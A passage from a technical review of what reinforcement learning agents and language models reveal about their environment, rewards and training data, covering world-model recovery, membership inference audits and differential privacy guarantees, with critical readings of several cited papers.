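Suppose a robot has a 35% chance of opening a door on each attempt. An experimenter lets it choose one of two goals for its next 20 attempts, either to succeed at most k times or to succeed more than k times. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the robot chose. The chance of at most 6 successes is 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is 60%. A capable robot therefore chooses "more than 6" when k is 6 and "at most 7" when k is 7. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 7 in 20.

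If p is the true probability, n is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a probability of one half, the error bound is 0.1 with sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.01 with sequences of 5,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank at about the rate the formula predicts, even though all the agents failed completely at some goals.

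Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only good at goals it can reach in the next step, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. Such an agent's action values would still reveal all of these probabilities. With a discount factor of 0 and a reward of 1 for entering a particular room, for example, an action's value is the probability that it leads to that room.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof of this kind of recovery to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, since an agent that picks between the bets by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best success rate and reveals nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also simplifies the bets to a choice between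 a run of successes and a run of failures, and the error falls roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original result.

These methods need an agent that will accept unusual goals and pursue them competently. A delivery robot built for a single job would never face such a choice.

### Floor plans from a robot's policy

The earliest study of this kind of leak was *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It trained simulated robots with one fixed goal on 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells, then tried to recover the plans from the robots' policies.

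Their attacker knew a lot in advance, including the possible states and actions, the reward function, the distribution of starting positions, the location of the goal and the boundary walls. The attacker could query the policy without seeing its parameters, and also knew that the free cells were all connected and that interior walls were one cell thick. Pan and colleagues needed such constraints because, as they point out, several sets of dynamics can explain the same policy.

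The attack started with random floor plans that obeyed the rules. For each plan, it trained a new robot and measured how often that robot's choices agreed with the target's. It kept the best plans, combined and altered them to make new ones, and repeated the process.

| Percentage of cells recovered | Policy reveals probabilities | Policy reveals only the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.55 | 61.31 |
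| Evolving the best plans | 95.83 | 89.55 |

The average of 95.83% corresponds to about two wrong cells out of 49, and 89.55% to about five. Random search got well over half the cells right, so the attack improved on it by 27 or 28 percentage points. The higher score for policies that reveal probabilities fits the levels of disclosure described earlier, though the two kinds of robot also learned by different methods.

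The robots that revealed only the chosen action had action values internally, but the attack didn't use them. Exact values at each location would have made the search unnecessary. Bumping into a wall and staying put both gave a reward of −0.1 and left the robot where it was, so they must have the same value. Anyone with these values could find the walls by checking which moves had exactly the same value as staying. Apart from rare coincidences, this would work without knowing the reward or the discount factor.

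Pan and colleagues also tried to identify which of several known environments a policy was trained in. They trained their own policies in each environment, recorded how well each policy performed in all of the environments, and used the results to classify the target policy. In a driving simulator with five levels of road friction, this method identified the correct level 94.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

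The researchers attribute the leak to memorization. In one example, a robot kept walking around obstacles after the researchers had removed them. They argue that a robot able to find its way around any building would reveal little about the one it trained in. The finding that better Reacher agents leak more is consistent with this argument, because those agents had become better at handling a single environment.

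### When the reward and the dynamics are both unknown

Most of these methods recover the dynamics by assuming a known reward or goal, just as reward recovery assumes known dynamics. Someone who knows neither can't separate them using the values alone. The delivery robot's value of 7 for "to Lab" has many explanations, including these:

| Where "to Lab" leads | Reward that gives a value of 7 |
|---|---|
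| Always to the Lab | −2 |
| To the Lab 4 times in 9, otherwise to the Dock | 0 |
| Back to the Hall | 0.7 |
| Always to the Dock | 1.6 |

All four leave every value in the robot's report unchanged. If the rewards can be anything, action values put no limit on the dynamics. A reader could choose any dynamics, subtract the discounted value of what follows each action from that action's reported value, and get rewards that reproduce the whole report. Extra goals don't help if their rewards are also unknown, because the same subtraction works for each goal separately.

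A preference for simple rewards can mislead a reader. Someone who assumes that moving between rooms has zero reward would choose the second explanation, conclude that the robot often gets lost, and miss the corridor penalty.

Watching the robot is more reliable. If it reached the Lab only 4 times in 9, the chance of ten trips all ending there would be about 1 in 3,300. Someone who sees those ten trips can be fairly sure that "to Lab" leads to the Lab. Keeping the floor plan secret therefore does little to protect the rewards for actions that users regularly see the robot take.

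## Can a model's outputs show which data it was trained on?

Two robots trained for the same job in the same building can report slightly different action values because they learned from different records. Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The tester usually has the record already and wants to know only whether the model's developers used it, but the answer can still be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained on records from an addiction clinic's patients, someone who works out that a patient's blood-pressure readings were in the training data also learns that the patient attended the clinic. Dataset owners use the same kind of test to catch developers who trained on their data without permission.

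A membership test gives each record a score and classifies the record as training data if the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of training records that reach the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other records that do. If 80 of 100 training records and 10 of 100 other records reach it, the detection rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the test's accuracy is 85%. Lowering the threshold can raise the detection and false-alarm rates but can't reduce them. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random other record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

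### Why action values could carry the signal

Each Q-learning update shrinks the Bellman error, which is the gap between the model's estimate and the value the Bellman equation predicts from a recorded step. Someone who has a record of the step and the model's values for the states before and after it can calculate this error. It should tend to be smaller for steps in the training data, because the updates shrink it for those steps. In *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), for example, an algorithm chooses among possible value functions by scoring each one, and the training data affect that score only through the Bellman error.

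Suppose rewards for deliveries to the Dock vary around an average of 6, and one log entry shows a reward of 8. If the robot learned about the Dock from this entry alone, it values "Deliver" there at 8, so the gap between its value and the logged reward is zero. If it learned from 99 other deliveries that average 6, the gap is 2. A tester could easily tell these two robots apart. But if the robot learned from all 100 deliveries, its value is 6.02, and the tester would have to distinguish a gap of 1.98 from one of 2. So rare records are the most exposed. A large neural network may also fit individual records more closely than this average does, especially if each state contains many details.

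A small gap alone is weak evidence that the robot trained on a delivery, because a delivery with a reward of exactly 6 would have almost no gap either way. Testers therefore often train their own models with and without certain records to learn what scores to expect in each case.

Training methods for fixed sets of records can leave another trace. A model that learns only from old records can't try an action to find out whether its estimate is too high, so some methods are deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare or absent in the data. *ORL-Auditor* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one called batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions similar to the recorded ones and combines two value estimates in a way that penalizes rare states. If human porters never took parcels to the Dock, a robot trained with such a method might value "to Dock" at 1 instead of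 5.4. A reader who knows that the Dock is a reasonable choice could infer that the records contain no such trips. This usually reveals which kinds of choices people made, not whether a particular person's record is in the data, unless only one person ever made a certain choice.

No one appears to have run a membership test on a model's reported action values. The closest work on values may be *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for removing the influence of chosen trajectories, which are recorded runs of states, actions and rewards, from a trained model. A hospital might need this when a patient asks it to erase their data. The method lowers the model's action values on the unwanted trajectories and raises them on the rest, then stabilizes the model with a second phase of training. By Gong and colleagues' own audit, it removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories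 in about 1.5% of the time that retraining would take.

Lowering the values could itself be a clue that data was deleted. In the Dock example, a robot that had never seen the delivery with a reward of 8 would value "Deliver" at 6. If deletion pushed the value well below 6, a reader might guess that someone had asked for a record to be removed.

### Recognizing training data from actions

Testers have had some success identifying training data from far less information than action values. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) used recorded trajectories and batch-constrained Q-learning to train simulated robots to hop, run and walk. The attacker saw only the sequences of actions that each trained model produced.

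The attacker first trained a shadow model, a stand-in for the target model, on data the attacker knew. The attacker then paired recorded trajectories with the shadow model's own trajectories from the same starting state, and trained a classifier to tell whether the shadow model had trained on the recorded trajectory in a pair. When applied to the target model, the classifier's accuracy exceeded 84% on single trajectories and 97% on groups of them. Longer trajectories made the attack more accurate. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute this to better training, which makes the link between a model's data and its behaviour more predictable.

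Du and colleagues later tested this attack on a dataset they had split at random. They trained models on each half and used the other half as the records from outside the training data. The attack's accuracy on new examples fell to 45–48%, no better than guessing. The original attack may therefore have worked by detecting how a set of trajectories was collected rather than by identifying individual trajectories. If so, it is much less of a threat to a patient whose record resembles thousands of others from the same hospital.

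The method that Du and colleagues propose is for the owner of a dataset who suspects that someone trained a model on it. The auditor again sees only the suspect model's actions, but scores them with action values from a critic of the auditor's own:

1. The auditor trains a critic on the dataset, along with 15 shadow models that differ only in their random starting points and training order.
2. For every state in a recorded trajectory, the auditor asks the suspect model and the shadow models for an action, and the critic gives each action a value.
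3. The auditor measures how far each model's list of values is from the shadow models' average. If the suspect's distance is not an outlier, the auditor concludes that the suspect trained on the trajectory.

Du and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, with five datasets per task and four training methods. They report accuracy above 95% and false-alarm rates below 2.88%, but some of their detailed results are worse. With their default distance measure, one training method averaged a false-alarm rate of about 12% on a two-legged walking robot. The rate varied greatly between pairs of datasets, so the false alarms were probably concentrated where two datasets resembled each other. Testing more trajectories from the same dataset would do little to correct such errors.

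The test also favours accusation, because the auditor treats the absence of a clear difference as evidence that the model was trained on the dataset. Du and colleagues set the significance level at 1%, which limits how often the test clears a model that was trained on the dataset, but not how often it accuses one that wasn't. When they lowered the level to 0.1%, the false alarm rate for the same training method on the walking robot rose by more than 10 percentage points.

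Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that the method recognizes whole datasets. They gave the suspect model a defence in which five sub-models each train on a different part of the data, and only sub-models that weren't trained on the trajectory in question choose the actions. The auditor still detected at least 98% of cases in the three main tasks. A dataset's owner can therefore still detect copying despite this defence, but a positive result for one trajectory doesn't show that the model learned from that trajectory.

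The suspect can also add random noise to its actions. Strong noise made detection much less reliable but reduced some models' performance by up to 25%.

### Language models

Tests of whether a language model was trained on particular data usually use token probabilities, which can carry the same information about a reward as advantages do. The best score to use in such a test depends on how the developers used the data.

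In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which pairs of human-compared answers had been used to tune a model to human preferences. Their tester sees each answer's probability under the tuned model and under a reference model, and divides the first by the second. The pair's score is the preferred answer's ratio minus the rejected answer's ratio.

On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the score had an AUC of 0.93 for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, when it was tuned with direct preference optimization. The AUC was only 0.52 when the developers first trained a separate reward model and then used it to tune the language model. Feng and colleagues explain that direct preference optimization fits the language model to the pairs, while the two-stage method fits only the reward model to them. The two-stage model was more private and also earned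 a higher average reward. On film reviews, an easier task, the AUC for direct preference optimization was 0.56.

When an automatic checker supplies the reward, as in training on mathematics problems, the training data may contain only prompts. The model writes its own answers, so a tester has no fixed answers to look for. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model before and after this training. The tester has both versions' token logits and a copy of the checker. For each prompt, the tester samples several answers from each version and measures how often they are correct and how far the token probabilities have shifted. A classifier combines these measurements.

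The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across two sizes of Qwen model and two training algorithms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected between 7% and 15% of training prompts, while none of 13 adaptations of older tests detected more than 2%. The evaluation used about 500 prompts, so a rate of 0.1% allows no false alarms, and the detection figures are rough estimates.

The test worked best on prompts the model was still learning to solve, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.94. It did little better than guessing on prompts the model could already solve reliably, because training on them changed almost nothing. Most false alarms came from easy prompts that the model had gotten better at without training on them.

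Liu and colleagues measured the share of correct answers to each prompt, which estimates the prompt's state value because the checker rewards only complete answers. After training, this share had the highest AUC of any single measurement. Yet in one of the four settings it detected almost no training prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because many prompts from outside the training data also had high values. A model's reported values might likewise separate training records from others on average without supporting a confident claim about any one record.

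Some audits plant distinctive data in advance. Many providers promise not to train on documents that business customers upload, and *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a way to check. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives good feedback to answers that include an odd stylistic pattern, such as a particular series of emojis. If the provider trains on the documents and feedback together, the model should become more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present. The auditor tests for this by comparing token log-probabilities with and without the marker.

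Chen and colleagues simulated 100 training pipelines for each of two tasks, and half of the pipelines broke the promise. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data. On question answering, the audit detected 67% of violations (confidence interval 33% to 77%) at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On meeting summaries, it detected 60%. Chen and colleagues describe a positive result as statistical evidence of influence, not definitive proof that the provider misused any individual document.

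The largest leak in a recent experiment came from information that the model never received directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. The teacher may see a confidential reference answer, such as a doctor's notes on a case. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trained student reveals which records the teacher used.

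Their tester has the record, can read the student's token log-probabilities, and trains eight reference models on similar data without the record. The student writes eight new answers, and the tester looks for tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than every reference model does. In one mathematics experiment, only 7% of tokens met this condition, so a simple average would hide the signal. The score counts these tokens in full and gives the others a small negative weight.

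Lu and colleagues tested 15 students on mathematics, medical questions and programming. Their new test had a mean AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older test on each student. Most of the improvement came from the new answers, since the best older test reached 0.826 when it used them too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new test detected between 21% and 74% of training records. Hiding the probabilities helped only partly, because a version of the test that used only the student's text still had a mean AUC of 0.75. Training with noise, which provides formal protection, reduced the AUC to about 0.5.

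### How often is an accusation right?

The probability that an accused developer is guilty depends on the test's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the share of tested models whose developers are guilty.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 trained on a stolen dataset. With a detection rate of 95%, the auditor catches 95 of the 100 guilty models. With a false-alarm rate of 2.88%, the auditor also accuses about 285 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 95 of 380 accusations are right, or one in four. In general, if p is the share of guilty models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are right is

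pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to the example above and to the highest detection rates given earlier for three of the language-model studies. For Liu and colleagues, the rate covers all prompts, including those the model could already solve.

| Study | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right if 1 in 100 are guilty | Right if half are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 95% | 2.88% | 25% | 97% |
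| Chen and colleagues | 67% | 10% | 6% | 87% |
| Lu and colleagues | 74% | 1% | 43% | 99% |
| Liu and colleagues | 15% | 0.1% | 61% | 99% |

In the last two rows, the formula applies to records rather than whole models, so "guilty" means the record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues' test misses most training prompts, but its accusations are the most reliable because false alarms are rare. Chen and colleagues report that 87% of their accusations were right, but half of the pipelines they simulated were guilty.

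If 1 model in 100 was trained on a given dataset, a test that detects 95% of those models would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, for 95% of its positive results to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take thousands of models that weren't trained on the dataset, and Du and colleagues had 120 for each dataset.

*RepoMark* (2025), a study of code-writing models, points out a further problem with real audits. Researchers can set a threshold using records that they know were or were not in the training data. An outside auditor doesn't have those labels, so the false-alarm rate from the laboratory is not guaranteed to hold for the suspect model. Planted markers may partly solve this problem. An auditor who chose the markers at random could also test markers that were never uploaded and see how often the suspect model responds to them.

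### Breach of privacy and proof of misuse

A test result can seriously breach someone's privacy and still be weak evidence that a developer misused data. Suppose the test raises the probability that someone attended the addiction clinic from 1% to 25%. An insurer or employer might act on that suspicion even though it is probably wrong, but a court should not find the developer liable on a 25% probability.

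A test's average performance is also a poor guide to one person's risk. A test that barely beats guessing overall may still work well on a patient with an unusual history, just as the single Dock delivery stood out when the robot had no others to learn from. The owner of a large dataset, by contrast, cares less about a few exposed records than about a consistent pattern across many.

The main difficulty in proving misuse is ruling out innocent explanations. A developer might have collected similar data independently or bought it from a shared supplier. Du and colleagues found that some trajectories were hard to tell apart from those in other datasets, and they suspect these trajectories show basic strategies that many programs discover. Planted markers are more convincing because an innocent developer has no reason to reproduce them, but they can't protect data the owner has already published.

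If other evidence, such as a former employee's statement, already puts the chance of guilt at 30%, a positive result at the rates Du and colleagues report raises it to about 93%. Without such evidence, a positive result is better used as a reason to ask to see the developer's training records.

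## Does training with noise keep the reward and the data private?

Adding random noise during training limits how much the finished model can reveal about its inputs. In the distillation experiments described earlier, the noise made a strong membership test no better than guessing. The usual formal guarantee for such training is differential privacy, which means that a small change in the protected input barely changes the probability of any output.

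Call two possible inputs, d and d′, neighbours if they differ by one such change. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set Z of possible outputs,

P(M(d) is in Z) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(d′) is in Z) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose someone starts out thinking d and d′ equally likely and then sees the trained model. If δ is negligible, ε limits how sure they can become:

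| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest confidence in one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 38 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | almost 100% |

δ is an allowance for failure and should be tiny. With a δ of 0.1, a method could publish all its private data in one run out of ten and still qualify.

The guarantee also covers anything computed from the output without using the private input again. If a model's action values are private, so are the advantages, ranking and recommendation computed from them. But protecting only the recommendations doesn't make the values behind them safe to publish.

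### One person's data or the whole reward function

The definition of a small change determines what the guarantee protects. It could cover a change in one person's records or a slightly different reward function, and these need very different amounts of noise.

A standard way to protect a number is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

where Δ is the most that a small change can move the number, and ε is below 1. Suppose the delivery robot values a Dock delivery at the average reward in its logs, where rewards lie between 0 and 10. Replacing one person's delivery out of 100 moves the average by at most 0.1. With ε at 0.9 and δ at 1 in 100,000, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.54. With 10,000 deliveries, 0.0054 is enough.

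Now suppose the owner wants to hide the reward function, and counts two reward functions as neighbours if no reward differs by more than 1. Switching to a neighbour can change the reward for every delivery in the logs by 1, so the average can also change by 1. The noise then needs a standard deviation of 5.4 for a value of 6, and longer logs don't reduce it as they do when the owner is protecting people.

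This kind of guarantee also weakens quickly for larger secrets. The corridor penalty of 2 is two steps away from no penalty, so the limit on the ratio is exp(2ε), or about 6 when ε is 0.9. For a penalty of 20, the limit would be exp(20ε), or about 66 million.

When a small difference in reward changes which room is best, the privacy guarantee limits how often the robot can choose correctly. If a Lab delivery earned 9 instead of 10 and a Dock delivery earned 7 instead of 6, the best room would change from the Lab to the Dock. These reward functions are neighbours, so private training must produce similar results for both. If training picks the right room with the same probability p in both cases, then p can be at most 2.46 × (1 − p), plus δ. The robot would therefore go to the wrong room at least 29% of the time.

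### What other people are told

A treatment recommendation has to depend on the patient's symptoms, so protecting patients' data can't require giving every patient nearly the same recommendation. Researchers therefore often use joint differential privacy, which requires that replacing one patient's data barely change the probability of any set of recommendations to the other patients. This guarantee holds even if the other patients all pool what they know.

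Joint differential privacy doesn't by itself make it safe to publish the value function. A clinic could satisfy it by randomizing only the recommendations and keeping the exact values on its own computers. But many systems achieve joint privacy in a way that also protects what they publish. Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*, state the rule these systems use, the billboard lemma. If a system computes something with ordinary differential privacy and posts it publicly, and each person combines it only with their own data, then the resulting recommendations are jointly private. If the system posts a noisy value function computed this way, the privacy guarantee covers its publication.

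In *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) prefer a guarantee for the released policy, because attackers can exploit a language model's logits as well as its answers. They call it trajectory-level differential privacy because it limits how much changing one person's whole trajectory in the training data can affect that policy. A private policy doesn't imply private action values, though, because the critic's values have no protection if the developers add noise only while training the actor.

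Under local differential privacy, each person's device randomizes their data before sending it. This protects the data in everything the system later computes, including the values, even if the operator is untrustworthy. It also reduces performance more, because the system never receives accurate data from anyone.

### Private values for a fixed policy

*Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup, 2016) introduced the first differentially private methods for the full reinforcement learning setting. These methods estimate the state values of one fixed policy from recorded trajectories. Neighbouring datasets differ in one whole trajectory, such as one patient's course of treatment.

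Both methods model the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, fit the weights to the total rewards in the records, and add Gaussian noise to the weights. Choosing how much noise to add is difficult. If only one patient reached a certain state, its estimated value depends entirely on that patient, even in a dataset of millions. Noise large enough for this worst case would ruin every estimate. Balle and colleagues instead base the amount of noise on how often each state appears in the data, with a correction so that the amount doesn't itself reveal too much.

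In theory, the squared error added by the noise can shrink with the square of the number of trajectories, provided that the records cover every state that matters. In a simulated chain of 40 states, meant to resemble patients recovering at different speeds, the private estimates approached the ordinary ones as the dataset grew. Forcing neighbouring states to share a value helped, because each patient then had less influence on any one weight. These tests used a strict ε of 0.1, but their δ of 0.1 is far too loose for medical records. The noise also grows with the largest possible total reward, which is 100 times the largest single reward at a discount factor of 0.99.

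The privacy guarantee for the patients in the records still holds when someone queries a new state, because the value of any state comes from the same noisy weights. Wang and Hegde's objection that the protection fails for new states therefore doesn't apply to these patients. The guarantee never covered the reward function, because a different reward function would change every trajectory at once.

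### Adding a random function to the action values

Wang and Hegde aim to protect the reward function, and they treat two reward functions as neighbours if they differ by at most 1 in any state and action. The usual way to train neural networks privately adds noise to each update, and it needs relatively little noise because only one record in a batch can differ. When the reward function changes, every record in the batch can differ, so this reason for using less noise no longer applies.

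Their algorithm adds a whole random function to the action values during Q-learning. A state is a number between 0 and 1, such as a position along a corridor:

1. For each action, the program draws a random curve over the states from a Gaussian process, which gives nearby states similar heights.
2. The program takes the action with the highest value after adding the curves.
3. After each batch of B steps, it updates the network using the noisy values, both for its current estimates and for the values of the next states.
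4. At set intervals it discards the curves and draws new ones, using J sets in all.

The program computes the value of the noise curve only at states where it is needed, then stores it. Repeated queries about the same state return the same noise, so nobody can remove it by averaging them.

The theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at least

σ = C · √(2(T/B) · ln(e + ε/δ)) / ε

where C = (v² + v) · L² and v = 4η(k + 1)/B. T is the number of training steps, η is the learning rate, and L limits how steeply the network's values can change between states. The number k sets a ceiling on the height of the curves. The proof fails if a curve goes above it, so the theorem adds the probability of this to δ. It also requires 2k to be larger than 8.68σ/√v, so that the curves usually stay below the ceiling.

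The guarantee also covers a separate actor if the actor learns only from the noisy action values. Common methods of estimating advantages use the rewards directly, so an actor trained with them isn't covered.

Wang and Hegde tested the algorithm on a program that moves left or right along a line and earns up to 0.5 per step for staying near the middle. Each episode had 50 steps, and training lasted 100 episodes. With new curves for every batch, training usually came close to the best result when σ was below 0.4. They calculated that a σ of 0.32 gives an ε of 0.9, and a σ of 0.74 gives an ε of 0.45. At the stricter ε of 0.45, a method that added noise to each reward and another that added noise to each network update both learned nothing.

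These results are hard to reconcile with the guarantee. Suppose the reward were reversed, so that the program earned 0.5 at either end of the line and nothing in the middle. No reward would change by more than 0.5, so the two reward functions are neighbours. As with the two rooms, a program trained with an ε of 0.9 can't learn the right direction more than 71% of the time on both tasks, so an algorithm that reliably learns whichever task it is given can't be that private.

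The cause is probably that the theorem uses C where its proof gives the square root of C. In the experiment, C was about 0.007 and its square root about 0.085, so σ should have been about 3.7 instead of 0.32. The settings also break the theorem's other condition, since 2k was 46, below the value of 8.68σ/√v, which was about 130. Raising k to fix this also raises σ. Meeting both conditions would require a σ of about 21, and no value in the task can exceed 25.

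A further result, on accuracy, has a similar problem. For tasks with a finite number of states n, Wang and Hegde state that the average error in the state values is at most

2√2 · σ / (√(πn) · (1 − γ))

which would shrink towards zero as the number of states grows. The steps of the proof give the same expression without n. A simple example shows why n can't help. If every state has one action that leads back to the same state, the noise in each state's reward shifts only that state's value. At a discount factor of 0.9, the average shift is about 8σ whether there are ten states or a million.

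Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, use the same kind of noise with action values that imitate human attitudes to risk, giving losses more weight than gains and exaggerating small probabilities. They define neighbouring reward functions in the same way, so their privacy guarantee also weakens for larger differences between reward functions.

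### Reconstructing rewards from private policies

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested whether private training stops someone from recovering the reward function. They trained policies on 24 maps of FrozenLake, a game in which a program crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. They used eight private algorithms, including Wang and Hegde's, at privacy levels from an ε of 0.1 to no privacy.

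The attacker knew the map's dynamics and the finished policy. They searched for a reward function that made the policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin, favoring small rewards. Prakash and colleagues then measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards.

The distance showed no clear relationship with ε. The attack recovered about as much from policies trained with strong privacy as from policies trained with none. The learning method mattered more, with policies from deep Q-learning the hardest to attack and policies from value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation directly, the easiest, although the two methods earned similar rewards. Wang and Hegde's algorithm earned much less reward than the others, and changing ε had no visible effect on what the attack recovered from it.

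Prakash and colleagues conclude that private training leaves the reward function exposed. Their results could also mean that the attack extracted little information from any of the policies. With value iteration at an ε of 0.1, the noise in each update had a standard deviation of 2,080, which would normally overwhelm the rewards in a small game. If an attack does equally well with and without such noise, it may be relying mostly on the map and the attack's own bias toward small rewards. The attack was still of some use, since some recovered rewards showed real obstacles and good routes.

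Two other details make the experiment harder to interpret. At an ε of 0.5, the recovered rewards had a variance of only about 10⁻¹⁹ across repeated runs, although each run should have had different noise. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed at zero, which might explain the small variance. They also compared rewards number by number, after adjusting for scale. That method counts a recovered reward function as wrong even if it differs from the true one only by potential shaping and would lead to the same decisions. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a small ε as proof that a reward is safe, but it doesn't measure how much leaked.

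### Why similar rewards are the wrong comparison

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs* (2024), explain why a guarantee for neighbouring reward functions does not protect what observers usually want to know. In one of their examples, forest rangers base their patrols on where the animals are. A poacher who watches the patrols wants to know which places the rangers value most, not whether the reward for visiting a valley is 10 or 11.

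A reward function ranks all possible policies by the total reward they would earn. Two reward functions can assign very different rewards and still rank every policy identically. For example, doubling all of the delivery robot's rewards changes one of them by 10 but doesn't change the ranking. The guarantee limits what someone can learn about small numerical differences, but it protects a ranking much less if only a large change would reverse it.

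Another possible defence is to make the policy itself as random as possible while still earning some minimum reward. Chirra and colleagues prove that this defence fails against an observer who knows exactly how often the policy takes each action in each state. The most random policy that earns the minimum is also the best policy for an agent that receives its ordinary rewards, multiplied by some positive number, plus a bonus for randomness. An observer who applies the form of inverse reinforcement learning designed for such agents recovers a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. This is true for any minimum reward above what purely random choices would earn.

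Suppose a robot makes a single choice among three rooms worth 10, 6 and 5. Its owner randomizes the choice so that the robot picks them 43.9%, 29.4% and 26.6% of the time. The natural logarithm of 43.9/29.4 is 0.4, and that of 29.4/26.6 is 0.1. The first is four times the second, just as the gap between the best two rewards is four times the gap between the second and third, so the randomness hides only the overall scale of the rewards.

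It does slow down an observer who has to estimate the probabilities by watching. In this example, the observer would need to see roughly 3,000 choices to be fairly sure that the robot prefers the room worth 6 to the room worth 5. But finding the best room takes far fewer, and in practice that may be all an observer needs. Chirra and colleagues gave an observer ten recorded runs in three kinds of task, including FrozenLake. The observer recovered a reward function, and the best policy for that function earned almost as much as the true best policy, even when the observed agent had acted very randomly.

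Chirra and colleagues also attacked Wang and Hegde's algorithm, this time with exact knowledge of the agent's behaviour. The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at only 0.31 in randomly generated tasks, 0.11 in FrozenLake and 0.09 in a grid of four rooms. Functional noise did hide the reward here, but it harmed the agent's performance unpredictably. In the four rooms, the total reward the agent collected varied widely between runs as the noise increased. Poor performance can itself hide the reward, because an agent that fails to pursue its reward reveals little about it.

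Neither research group let the attacker read the action values, which would normally reveal more than the agent's behaviour does. Chirra and colleagues propose their own remedy, in which the agent deliberately misleads observers while still earning a guaranteed minimum reward.

### Protection for people in 2025 and 2026

Training with noise has a firmer basis for protecting individuals' data than for protecting the reward, because each person has less influence as the dataset grows. The practical question is how much the noise reduces performance.

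Rio and colleagues trained neural-network policies with trajectory-level privacy. Their algorithm calculates a separate update from each person's data, shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size, averages the updates from a group of people and adds noise to the average. It uses each person's data for one policy update and then discards it. These are the average total rewards after training:

| Task | No privacy | Less noise | More noise |
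|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 493 | 496 | 376 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −82 | −83 | −90 |
| Running robot | 2,106 | 1,549 | 1,328 |
| Hopping robot | 2,208 | 645 | 809 |
| Insulin dosing, first version | 79 | 110 | 17 |
| Insulin dosing, second version | 100 | 21 | −25 |

Adding noise reduced the reward by almost nothing in the two simplest tasks until ε approached 1. The reward fell much more in the harder tasks, even though Rio and colleagues used less noise for them. In the dosing tasks, which simulate patients with type 1 diabetes, the two noise levels correspond to an ε of about 38 and about 8. The average reward in the second version fell from 100 to below zero, although Rio and colleagues describe the effect on performance as limited. The reward appeared to improve in the first version, but this may be chance because the results varied a lot between runs.

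Rio and colleagues note that many practitioners accept an ε between 1 and 10 because the guarantee covers the worst case, and real attacks usually achieve less. This is a reasonable argument for an ε of 8 if someone also tests the model with strong attacks. An ε of 38 offers no meaningful formal protection.

Q-learning from stored records is harder to protect because it uses the same records many times and each use adds to the privacy loss. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) limits this reuse by updating the policy only once per batch of people. At each update, the algorithm picks a value function at random, favouring those that fit the data well and predict high rewards. If the total ε is 1 and δ is 1 in 100,000, each of 100 updates gets an ε of only about 0.01.

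The whole sequence of chosen value functions satisfies ordinary differential privacy, so the recommendations are jointly differentially private by the billboard lemma. Publishing these value functions is therefore safe for the people in the data, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the reward function.

The paper measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Without privacy, the bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of people, K. Privacy adds a term that grows with K^(3/5). To cut the average loss per person to a tenth, the system would need about 100 times as many people without privacy, and about 316 times as many once the privacy term dominates. Two earlier papers claimed square-root growth with privacy for a simpler class of problems, but the 2026 paper finds errors in their proofs. Its evidence is mainly theoretical,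 with one small simulation.

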